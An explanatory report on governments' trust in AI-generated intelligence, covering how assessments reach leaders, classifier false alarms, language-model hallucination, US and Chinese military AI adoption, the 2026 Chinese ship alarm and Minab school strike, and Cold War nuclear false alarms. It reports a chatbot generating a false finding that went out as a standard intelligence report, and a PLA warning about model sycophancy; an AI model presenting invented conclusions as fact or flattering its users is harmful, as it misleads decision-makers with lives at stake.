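# Government trust in AI-generated intelligence and the risk of rushed decisions under political pressure

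## What is AI-generated intelligence, and how does it reach leaders?

AI-generated intelligence is an intelligence finding or report whose content comes wholly or partly from an artificial intelligence system. "Intelligence" here means information about foreign powers, armed groups and other threats that a government agency gathers and interprets for policymakers. Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, describes this in *AI and Expertise* as delegation. Policymakers cannot sit in on another country's deliberations, so an intelligence service watches, listens and interprets for them. AI now does some of both the collection and the interpretation, contributing anything from a label on a satellite picture to a complete written assessment. Some AI-generated intelligence has been alarming and false. In 2026, a chatbot misidentified the cargo of a Chinese ship that US forces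 then planned to board, according to CNN sources cited in The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* (2026).

### From collection to decision

Raw intelligence is collected material, such as a satellite photograph or an intercepted call, that no analyst has yet assessed. If a photograph seems to show mobile missile launchers leaving their base, an imagery specialist first identifies the shapes. (For an intercept, the equivalent work is decrypting and translating.) An analyst who follows that country's forces then considers what the movement means. Launchers leave base for exercises, for repairs and for war, and the analyst can't tell which from one picture. So the analyst looks at what the unit did in earlier years, intercepts from the same week and any reports from human sources, and writes a judgment. Colleagues and supervisors review the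 draft, and other agencies may dispute it. The reviewed judgment is called finished intelligence.

The report then goes to the people who need it. A field commander usually gets it through an intelligence staff, on a shared screen or at a briefing. A head of government gets a much shorter version. In the United States, this is often an item in the President's Daily Brief, a summary that intelligence officers prepare each day. Each handover shortens the material, leaving less room to explain the reasons for doubt.

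A confidence level is an agency's statement (low, moderate or high) of how good the evidence behind a judgment is. It is separate from the likelihood of the event. For example, an agency might judge with low confidence that missile launchers are probably on exercise. "Probably" describes the chance that this is an exercise, while "low confidence" means that the evidence is thin and one more photograph could overturn the judgment. A leader who remembers only "probably" will miss that warning.

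Warning intelligence is reporting meant to alert leaders to a threat early enough for them to act. Full analysis and review can take days, but a launcher can fire within the hour, so urgent reports may skip steps. A commander may see a photograph of the launcher with a one-line caption before anyone has checked it against other evidence. False warnings therefore pass through the fewest checks before reaching leaders, but delays to accurate warnings also do the most damage.

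### What AI does along the way

The oldest use of AI in intelligence is flagging material for analysts to review. In 2017 the Pentagon began Project Maven to deal with drone video. Stanley (2026), the department's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress in *Written Statement for the Record* that analysts then spent sixteen-hour days watching video feeds for tiny anomalies. Maven's engineers bet that a model could search the footage and show analysts the moments worth checking. Other models translate languages or process data, which were among the areas covered by the CIA's roughly 300 AI projects in 2025, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* (2026).

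Software that combines intelligence sources also predates chatbots. *From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman, 2026) describes how the National Security Agency, which collects US signals intelligence, deployed such software in Iraq in 2007 to counter roadside bombs. It merged intercepts with satellite images, material from raids and reports from the ground. Information that had taken days or weeks to reach soldiers now reached them in hours or minutes.

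Using AI for drafting is newer. Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said in April 2026 that AI "coworkers" would help to draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts with the agency's standards for analysis. "It won't do the thinking for our analysts," he added, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Drafting a key judgment is hard to keep separate from thinking, since the key judgment is the part that leaders read. Writing about digital tools in general, the naval intelligence analyst Edmondson argues in *Judgment Under Tempo* that platforms that reward speed and readability can gradually make deeper understanding harder to sustain, and that the loss rarely appears as an immediate error.

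At the end of the path to leaders, decision-support software gathers data and proposes conclusions or actions, which a person may accept or reject. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) lists tasks that military versions can already help with, including telling friendly forces from hostile ones, routing units and generating courses of action.

### An alert and a written conclusion go wrong differently

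A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories fixed in advance. Grossman and Goldman give the example of one that labels images as showing a jeep, a truck, a tank or none of these. Classifiers typically produce a score, and the surrounding system acts when the score crosses a threshold that someone has to choose. In a search for launchers, a lower threshold catches more real ones but also raises more false alarms.

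When a classifier searches for something rare, most of its alerts can be false even if its error rate is low. Suppose 100,000 images arrive in a day and ten of them show launchers on the move. A classifier that catches 90 percent of real cases and wrongly flags only 1 percent of the rest will produce nine true alerts and about a thousand false ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is real. This is tolerable if everyone treats an alert as a reason to check the image, but treating one as a finding is dangerous. The errors are at least easy to picture, such as a box drawn around a fuel truck with a confidence score beside it. Engineers can measure how often they occur by running the model on images whose contents they already know.

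A large language model, the technology behind chatbots, learns from an enormous body of text to predict what words come next. It can summarize a hundred intercepts in a paragraph, but it also produces hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact. Grossman and Goldman call these a natural consequence of how such models work. Wrong answers can be as grammatical and nuanced as right ones. In the launcher case, the mistake might be a sentence such as "The brigade has deployed with live warheads," written in the same even tone as the nine accurate sentences around it, and nothing in the wording would show that it was false. There is also no threshold to adjust. Because training takes months, a model can be out of date about the events most important to a crisis unless someone supplies it with newer documents. Good data on warfare are also scarce, which Grossman and Goldman regard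 as a fundamental limit. They contrast this with computer code, where examples are plentiful and answers are fairly easy to check.

The errors can compound when a language model summarizes a classifier's output. If the classifier gives a picture a score of 0.71 and the language model writes "launchers have left the base," the summary leaves out the score, which was the only sign of doubt.

Readers may show automation bias, which means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn and colleagues divide this bias into errors of commission, where people act on wrong guidance, and errors of omission, where they fail to act because no alert came. Readers may also show algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's output even when the evidence shows it is the better guide. Kahn and colleagues note that most of the concern is about automation bias, because AI errors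 now tend to be plausible falsehoods instead of obvious failures, but they hold that aversion can do equal harm.

### How far adoption had gone by late 2026

The main US policy is a memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). (The Department of Defense now calls itself the Department of War.) Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, signed it on January 9, 2026, and presented it in a speech on January 12 (Holland & Knight, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, 2026). The department plans to give about three million civilian and military personnel access to leading American AI models, at all classification levels, and to have the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release. One of the memo's seven lead projects, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for everything from campaign planning to "kill chain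 execution," meaning the steps from finding a target to striking it. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" may waive any requirement that is not in statute, and the memo lists testing and certification among the possible blockers.

By May 2026 the department's general chatbot platform, GenAI.mil, had more than 1.2 million users, according to Stanley. That is about 40 percent of the target in four months. The department had trained more than 30,000 people, about one for every forty users. These totals cover all kinds of office work, so they do not show how many people were handling intelligence.

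The Maven Smart System, which grew out of the 2017 project, is the tool closest to the subject. This decision-support system combines computer vision, other machine learning and data from many sources to help identify targets. Kahn and colleagues report that, before 2026, twenty people using it in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than two thousand in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Stanley said it had over 50,000 users and described it as a single view for everyone from the forward-deployed operator to the president. An item can therefore go from the field to the White House in one system, with fewer handovers at which somebody might question it.

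Official claims about Maven's speed should be treated with caution. Stanley told Congress that in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 US campaign against Iran, Maven and a companion data platform helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets and cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds." A page later in the same statement, he said the time needed to synchronize targeting in the region had fallen from weeks to hours. These may be different steps in the process, but Stanley did not explain how the department measured either. The number of targets struck also does not show how many were the right ones.

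Ellis said the CIA had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Defense One reports only that AI generated it, while Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes it as written with no human involvement. Ellis's timetable puts AI coworkers in all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years, according to Semafor, and Defense One reports that officers are to manage teams of AI agents within a decade. So by late 2026, a first fully machine-written report had been documented at the CIA, but routine use was documented only in its plans. Several US officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools under different orders and safety standards, The Jerusalem Post reported.

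Evidence on China is plentiful but indirect. For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) drew on more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024. They found requests for decision-support systems at every level, including tools to predict political events from news and social media. They suggest that the PLA wants these systems partly to make up for perceived weaknesses in its officers. Most of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which looks like experimentation. The requests don't show whether any of the projects produced a workable system.

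Later sources support the same conclusion but do not fill that gap. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* (2025) judged that the PLA had likely bought generative AI for intelligence work and was likely using models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, based partly on claims by a contractor with a product to sell. In November 2026, two US House committees cited procurement records in which the Chinese military sought servers able to run DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen for a command system, according to *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), a trade site's rewrite of a news agency story. Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA’s New Revolution in Military Affairs*, concluded that outsiders cannot accurately gauge how far Chinese forces have adopted AI because they lack reliable access to information.

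Chinese military writers have the same worries as American ones. Recorded Future cites PLA-affiliated researchers who wrote in 2024 that language models hallucinated too seriously to be used directly on open-source intelligence. In June 2026 the PLA's official newspaper called sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, a "severe threat" (Liu, 2026, *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*). But there is also a strong push for speed in China. Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads a PLA engineering university, argued in a leading Chinese defense journal that AI should automate decision-making in real time, according to a Ukrainian news report (Сизов, 2026, *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах*).

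### The official case for speed

Officials who want faster adoption have a serious argument, which is that agencies collect more intelligence than their analysts can process. *AI+ Intelligence*, published by SCSP, a nonprofit that advocates for AI, describes this gap as growing. If that is right, an intercept that no machine reads will often go unread, and missing a real warning is as much a failure as issuing a false one. Human reviewers also make mistakes, for example when they are sixteen hours into a shift of watching drone video.

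Opportunities are also brief. In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit*, the CIA's director, Ratcliffe (2026), recalled that the window for capturing Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, was a matter of minutes. Defense One (2026) reported that Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, said faster AI-enabled intelligence now permits missions that would have been impossible years ago. Caution has drawbacks too. Ratcliffe said that buying and clearing a new tool often used to take the CIA three years or more, by which time it was outdated, and that no approach to new technology is free of risk. Officials add that the United States must not face China with slower tools. The January memorandum concludes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Alignment is the match between what an AI system does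 and what people intend it to do.

Most of the support for this comes from officials, who naturally describe the operations that went well. But the arguments about volume and unread warnings do not depend on those stories. The claim that adopting AI quickly leads to deciding quickly is weaker. A government could install every new model within 30 days and still spend a night checking the one report that might start a war. Ratcliffe acknowledges this need for care, saying that good intelligence will always require good judgment and that only people can decide which path to follow. The memorandum's incentives, however, favor speed. It orders monthly reporting on deployment speed and cycle time, along with measures of usage and mission impact and benchmarks for "model objectivity," but no count of how often AI-generated reports turn out to be false.

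## What went wrong in the Chinese ship alarm and the Minab strike of 2026?

Outsiders learn about failures mostly from journalists because there is no count of false AI-generated reports. Two cases from the 2026 US war with Iran have caused particular concern in Congress. In one, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship after a chatbot misidentified its cargo. In the other, a US missile hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran. A military database still listed the school as a naval facility. Three senators cited both cases as possible AI failures, but the evidence that AI caused the error is much stronger for the ship than for the school.

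### How a cargo list led to a boarding operation

Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the ship incident on September 18 in a CNN article, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. That spring, an intelligence report had circulated across the US military with the claim that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program.

The report began when an analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence reporting on the ship's manifest, or cargo list, according to *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* (Ornedo, 2026). The material came from Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii, according to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026). Accounts differ on whether the analyst worked there or at its parent command. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted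 communications and other signals) and generated the conclusion that the cargo included nuclear weapons components.

It is not clear how the chatbot went wrong. It may have hallucinated a detail, or it may have read too much into a real entry, since some equipment for a nuclear program, such as vacuum pumps, also has ordinary industrial uses. The way to catch either error was to check the chatbot's answer against the source documents, and there is no sign that anyone did this before the report went out.

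The mixture of sources made that comparison more important. Analysts look for corroboration, which is support from a second source whose errors are independent of the first's. If one chatbot reads a public shipping record and an intercept and concludes that they match, someone has to check that conclusion. Otherwise, the chatbot's error could look like corroboration from two sources.

The analyst then used AI again to turn its false answer into a standard intelligence report, and circulated the report. Ynet notes that military decision-makers are used to treating documents in this format as reliable. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, writes that the format apparently made a flawed analysis look like a conventional product. Readers normally take the format as a sign that a trained person has weighed the evidence.

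A clear label disclosing AI's role would have helped here, but there probably wasn't one, because officials learned of that role only when they investigated. A second analyst may also not have reviewed the draft, but that is less certain, because a supervisor could have read the fluent text and noticed nothing odd.

Many people read the report once it was circulating, but nobody is known to have challenged it until the last moment. Central Command, not the Pacific headquarters, is responsible for US forces in the Middle East, so the people who prepared the operation were probably far from the analyst. Schuler cites CNN's finding that military and intelligence organizations have no single standard for verifying AI-generated information, so an officer who received the report couldn't know which checks it had passed.

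Armed personnel were preparing to board and military aircraft were in the air by the time the doubts arose. Officials then looked more closely at the report, learned that AI had helped to produce it and found that the chatbot was wrong about the cargo. This was the only check that worked, and it seems to have involved checking the report against its source material, without any special technology. Someone with the right access could have done that on the day the analyst wrote the report.

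Nobody has said publicly why the officials looked again. If a rule requires someone to re-examine the evidence before every boarding, the safeguard worked as designed, though very late. If they looked again only because one officer happened to feel uneasy, the United States avoided a confrontation by luck, and a busier officer might miss the next error.

Starting preparations before the checks were complete was not in itself a mistake, because a ship can reach port within days, and getting aircraft and a boarding team ready keeps the option of boarding open while analysts work. But early preparation only helps if someone is checking the intelligence in the meantime, and CNN's account suggests that serious checking began near the end.

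A special operations command analyst wrote the report, and other people caught the error. CNN's text, which Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes at length, describes officials who "dug deeper into the report put together by a special operations command analyst." The Jerusalem Post mistakenly reported that the analyst found that AI had generated the report, which makes it look as if the analyst's own checking had worked.

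### How solid the ship story is

CNN relied on four unnamed sources. All four described plans to intercept the ship, according to the passage that Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) reproduces, but only two said armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two and another source said planes were in the air. The best-known quotes, that the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war," came from a single source.

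The remark about a war is also an opinion about what would have happened next. Boarding a Chinese ship could have led to an armed clash, or to an embarrassed boarding team and a diplomatic protest. At least one of CNN's sources criticized the wider push for AI, saying it "allows you to get to a bad idea faster." A source with that view might well choose the most alarming description.

Many outlets repeated the story, but they were working from CNN's report, so their agreement is not corroboration. Several basic facts are still missing:

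- **The cargo.** CNN could not determine what the ship was really carrying.
- **The time available.** CNN did not specify where the ship was bound, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Without the destination, outsiders can't judge how long commanders had to decide.
- **The tool.** CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. It drew on classified intercepts in government databases, which suggests a system on a government network. For accuracy this may matter little, since a former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones.
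- **The chain of command.** It is not known whether the report reached Hegseth or the president, or whether a commander had already given the order to board. CNN's phrase, "just before the planned operation," fits both an approved operation and one awaiting approval.

The Pentagon has not provided the missing details. Schuler and Ynet report that it did not respond to CNN, while Raw Story says that it declined to comment. A department official told Ornedo only that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports or "alleged operational planning."

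The main response from Congress was a letter from Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, the senior Democrats on the Senate's intelligence, armed services and defense spending panels (IANS, *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, 2026). They wrote to Hegseth and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, asking for inspectors general to be given unrestricted access to investigate the ship incident and the Minab strike. They also wanted investigators to look for other serious failures the government had not disclosed.

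The senators thought the administration had put fast adoption of AI ahead of governance. They criticized it for revoking National Security Memorandum 25, a Biden-era directive on AI in national security. They accepted that AI has proper uses in analysis, but said no intelligence product should go out with AI-generated errors, especially a product that might prompt an attack on a nuclear-armed adversary.

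The letter shows how seriously senior members of Congress took CNN's report, but it adds no evidence for it. The senators wrote of a "potential AI-hallucination" and cited a public report as their basis. IANS points out that the material they released did not independently establish either failure. According to a newsletter item that Sommer (2026) reposted, a CNN source said such hallucinations were not isolated. This third-hand claim is weak evidence, but inspectors general could find out whether it is true.

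CNN's story is probably right in outline. Its two named reporters gave specific details and distinguished between what different sources knew. But the claim that war was close deserves much less confidence than the claim that a chatbot misidentified the cargo.

### The outdated record in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school. UN and Iranian officials cited by Air Force Times said at least 168 people died, most of them children under 12. Other reports give somewhat different totals.

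The school stood fewer than 100 yards from a naval installation of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The building had once been inside the compound. Amnesty International found from satellite images that a wall separating the two had appeared between 2013 and 2016. Reuters found that by 2026 the school had its own website and was active on social media.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarizes a Los Angeles Times investigation which found that an American analyst flagged the change in 2019 using a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the warning never reached commanders. The military reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry.

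This was a known weakness. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old.

The New York Times reported that the imagery of the Minab site was seven years old. If that and Amnesty's date for the wall are both right, the wall should already have been visible, so old imagery cannot fully explain the mistake. Catching the mistake also required someone to compare the image with an earlier one, or to ask why part of a naval compound had gained its own wall and a separate entrance.

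Later reviews were supposed to provide more chances to catch the error. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes the usual process for a fixed target chosen in advance. Military lawyers scrutinize the target list, and reviewers look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, they can have computer vision software compare images for changes. It is unclear whether anyone requested that comparison in this case.

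Another step, target vetting, checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate, but it is optional, and it is unclear whether anyone started it for Minab. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to do the work.

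### The dispute over AI's part in the strike

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI tools were helping US forces sift vast amounts of data during the campaign, and stressed that humans always make the final call, according to The Truth International's *US confirms AI tools used in Iran war*. Air Force Times reports that the Maven targeting system, which had Anthropic's model Claude built into it, helped US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. These reports don't show that AI selected the school. On March 12, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether it had, and whether a person had verified the target.

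Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame people. They say the compound was probably on a target list that the United States had compiled over decades, whereas the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. CNN's sources gave a compatible account, saying that Central Command created the coordinates from outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, also told Military Times that AI was not the main problem, though he had no inside knowledge of the strike.

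The three senators' letter suggested a larger role for AI. It cited public reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated geographical data, according to IANS. Shanahan, speaking to Albergotti, warned more generally that people might come to rely too much on machine outputs and cut short their own review. AI could have contributed in this way without choosing the school. Hitting 1,000 targets in a day means more than forty an hour, and people have to confirm every one. There were also fewer people to raise objections. Air Force Times cites a Politico report that Hegseth had cut the staff of the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence by about 90 percent, and Central Command's civilian casualty team from ten people to one.

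The evidence favors blaming people for the original error. The 2019 note was in a system that commanders did not see, and the entry stayed wrong through several reviews. If some of those reviews took place in quieter years, they are also evidence that more time alone would not have saved the school. It is still unclear whether the pace of an AI-assisted campaign removed the last chance to notice the mistake, because nobody has disclosed how long anyone spent on this target in the final 48 hours.

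Albergotti goes further, arguing that AI would probably not have made this mistake because a simple internet search could have revealed the school. Some targeting experts agree in part, telling the Los Angeles Times that an automated comparison with services such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for people to review. That seems right for this case, but it doesn't show that AI judges targets better in general. Pentagon data from 2024, now old, put Maven's accuracy at identifying objects at roughly 60 percent, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. More importantly, even a perfect model would have repeated the error if its only source was the official database.

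The records that could settle the matter may not exist. A spokesperson said that the US military had "no way of knowing" whether it used AI in specific airstrikes, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). If the military kept no such record for Minab, we can conclude very little from the lack of evidence against the software.

The Truth International reported that a preliminary investigation found US forces responsible for the strike. But the lawmakers who had written to the Pentagon were still waiting for an official explanation in late March, according to Air Force Times, and the three senators were still calling for an investigation in September. So the accounts of the missed note and the ship still depend on journalists and their sources.

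### Why one check would not have caught both errors

An outdated fact was once true, so real documents usually support it. An officer who traced the Minab entry to its origin would have found a genuine record of a naval facility and might have felt reassured. Newer information, such as a recent photograph or the school's website, would have exposed the mistake. In the ship case, a new photograph would not have shown what was in the hold, but officials found the error once they examined how the analyst had produced the report.

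The ship report also attracted more attention than the Minab target. Nuclear components on a Chinese ship are startling, and a boarding risked a clash with a nuclear-armed power. The building in Minab was one of more than 1,000 targets that day, and its entry looked routine. That may be why somebody rechecked the ship report while the error in Minab went unnoticed, although two cases cannot establish a pattern. The outcome of the ship incident is not reassuring, because the chatbot's mistake might have gone unnoticed if it had concerned an unremarkable Iranian warehouse.

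AI could also make an outdated fact harder to spot. Suppose an officer asks a language model to summarize the file on the Minab compound. The original entry may carry a date that would show a careful reader how old it is, but the model might leave out the date and write that the site "is a naval facility." An officer who checked the summary for hallucinations would conclude that it was correct, because it would match the official record.

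## How were false machine warnings caught before today's AI?

Long before chatbots, military officers had to decide within minutes whether to believe a machine's warning. The best-documented cases come from nuclear warning systems, in which computers use satellite and radar data to show officers how many missiles are on the way. Four false alarms are especially well known: two in the United States, in 1979 and 1980, one in the Soviet Union in 1983, and one in Russia in 1995.

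### Two kinds of sensor

US missile warning satellites detect the heat of a burning rocket motor, and ground radars then detect the missile itself in flight. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) described this use of two kinds of sensor, called "dual phenomenology", as a fundamental feature of the system in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. The sensors respond to different physical effects, so a false signal in one is unlikely to appear in the other. For example, a hot spot on the ground can look like a missile in infrared satellite data, but it gives a radar nothing to track.

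On October 3, 1979, an old rocket body falling out of orbit triggered a false warning on a single West Coast radar that a submarine had launched a missile that would land off Oregon. William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, joined the conference call at 4 a.m. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, described how chilling it was to hear NORAD, the US-Canadian command that assesses such warnings, repeat "we have high confidence in the system" with four or five minutes left. The phrase probably meant that the equipment was working, but someone just out of bed could easily take it as a judgment about the missile. Procedures required the Pentagon's duty officer to bring in Brzezinski and the defense secretary, but the officer held back because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted moment of impact was passing.

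Waiting for a second sensor takes time. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and the northern radars detect it several minutes after the satellites do. A missile from a submarine near the coast can arrive sooner. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a history based on declassified records, cites the scholar Bruce Blair's argument that the safeguard of waiting for a second sensor weakened in the late 1970s, when US war plans came to include launching missiles while an attack was under way.

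### How officers assessed a warning

Four command posts received the warnings: NORAD's in Colorado, the Pentagon's, the Pentagon's backup in Maryland and that of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. They assessed any doubtful signal together by telephone, in conferences that brought in more senior people as the apparent danger grew. Hart and Goldwater gave these figures for January 1979 to June 1980:

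| Conference | Who joined | Task | Times held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers | Decide whether a signal was a threat | 147 for possible threats, 3,703 routine |
| Threat assessment | Senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Judge the threat and start protecting forces | 4 |
| Missile attack | All senior personnel, including the president | Decide how to respond | 0 |

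The procedure let duty officers dismiss nearly everything without waking a senior official. It also had to deal with missiles that were real but harmless. In March 1980 Soviet submarine missiles took off from the Kuril Islands, and the possible landing area for one of them included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980) recorded in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the threat assessment conference ended five minutes later, once the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. A second sensor could not have ruled out an attack, because it would have confirmed the launch.

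### November 1979: test data on the live screens

On November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a mass Soviet attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. A simulated attack meant for testing NORAD's computers had reached the live display. In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) passed on the account that Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote for President Jimmy Carter. NORAD's staff could not tell at first that the attack was false.

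Some sensor data also reached SAC and the Pentagon directly, rather than through NORAD's computer. Within a minute, officers there noticed inconsistencies. The satellites were working normally and had detected no launches, and the radars showed no submarine missiles. A threat assessment conference judged the warning false in less than six minutes. By then ten fighters were taking off. The president's airborne command post also took off, without the president.

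Test software was running on NORAD's main computer, and its output "inexplicably" passed into the warning display. The usual explanation is that somebody loaded the wrong tape, which the National Security Archive calls a distortion. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer, but the request failed for lack of funds. After the alarm, the military built a separate test facility for $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors.

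Popular accounts also exaggerate the military response. Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) says US bomber and missile forces went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had raised their alert level. Brown's memo is the better source because he wrote it within two weeks of the false alarm and had access to the records. But he was also defending a system that his own department ran. The National Security Archive later published a headline stating that NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an "attack was underway," which contradicts his account. Carter wrote on the memo that the mistake "should have been reported to me immediately." Brzezinski's deputy called Brown's explanation "an unbelievable fuzzy-ball," according to notes in the State Department's *National Security Policy*.

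### June 1980: a faulty chip

At 2:26 a.m. on June 3, 1980, SAC's screen showed two submarine missiles heading for the United States, and the number soon jumped to 200. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. In less than two minutes SAC had ordered its bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines, a precaution it took even when it knew the data were doubtful. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, reports that after six minutes SAC's screen showed 2,020 intercontinental missiles, and after twelve the Pentagon's screen showed 200 missiles and then 220 more that had supposedly already landed.

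The officers disbelieved the warning because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern and different command posts were seeing different attacks. Hart and Goldwater found that every post had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The Pentagon's duty officer then called a threat assessment conference, mainly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the conference also triggered protective measures, so an airborne command post in the Pacific took off even after NORAD had confirmed there was no attack. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display.

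The cause was a 46-cent chip. To test its lines, NORAD constantly sent the other posts messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip changed some of the zeros to twos. NORAD's own screen received its data by another route, and NORAD could not see what it was sending. On June 6, while engineers were trying to reproduce the fault, it recurred and SAC's crews started their engines a second time. Official sources disagree about how far this second alarm escalated. GAO listed it as a threat assessment conference, but the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, says it stayed below that level.

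NORAD changed the test message so that it no longer looked like an attack warning. It also installed a screen showing what it was sending, and software that compared each outgoing message with the data behind it. *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980) describes a new rule that SAC would wait for NORAD's assessment or direct sensor data before preparing its bombers. SAC had previously reacted to the message alone.

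The June alarm may also be the source of the most famous story about the November alarm. Robert Gates, later CIA director, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at 3 a.m. to report 250 missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. A third call, reporting that other systems had detected nothing, came one minute before Brzezinski planned to phone Carter. Gates heard this from Brzezinski and connected it with the exercise data that caused the November alarm, which UPI (2019) also places at 3 a.m. But the details fit June 3 better, when the alarm began at 2:26 a.m. and lasted half an hour, and the missile count rose from 200 to more than 2,000. The November assessment took less than six minutes, which leaves little time for three calls.

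### September 1983: Petrov and the Soviet satellites

Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the Soviet satellite warning center near Moscow on the night of September 26, 1983, when the computer reported an American missile launch, then four more. Relations with the United States were tense because Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier. After about five minutes, Petrov decided the alarm was false.

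His main reason, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, was that a real attack would have involved far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the satellites, and ground radar showed nothing. His distrust was well informed. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) says he spent most of his time refining the system's software, and that the system had entered service in 1982 before it was fully ready. WGBH's *The Unsung Soviet Officer Who Averted Nuclear War* (2017) says that data from other satellites seemed to confirm the attack. If so, the confirmation was weak, because those satellites were the same kind of instrument. The usual explanation for the alarm is that sunlight reflecting off high clouds looked like rocket exhaust.

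The radar evidence was weaker than it sounds. When Petrov decided, the radar screen would have been empty even in a real attack, because radar could detect missiles from the United States only some minutes later. So his judgment rested mostly on the number of missiles and his knowledge of the system.

Petrov could not launch anything, although popular accounts make him the only person standing between the alarm and a war. *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (Sweeney, 2022), for example, describes his job as alerting his superiors for an immediate nuclear response. His warning would have gone to senior commanders and then to the political leadership, and radar data would have started to arrive while they considered it. His decision still mattered because frightened leaders might not have waited. WGBH says he recorded a malfunction instead of alerting his superiors, while other accounts say he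 telephoned them to report a false alarm. Most of what outsiders know about his reasoning comes from interviews he gave years later, in which he sometimes stressed logic and sometimes, as in Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2000), "a funny feeling in my gut." Petrov said that foreigners tended to exaggerate his heroism.

### January 1995: a real rocket with a harmless purpose

On January 25, 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from Andøya, off the coast of northern Norway, to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators saw an unidentified rocket climbing from a region where American missile submarines might patrol. It looked like a submarine-launched missile, which could have reached Russia in about ten minutes.

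Petrov's argument about numbers would not have helped here, because Russian planners feared that an attack might begin with a single missile exploding at high altitude to blind their radars. By the usual account, the alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin and activated the briefcase through which a Russian president can authorize a nuclear launch. The radar crews kept tracking the rocket and within minutes saw that it was heading away from Russia. No other missiles appeared. Norway had notified Russia of the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crews.

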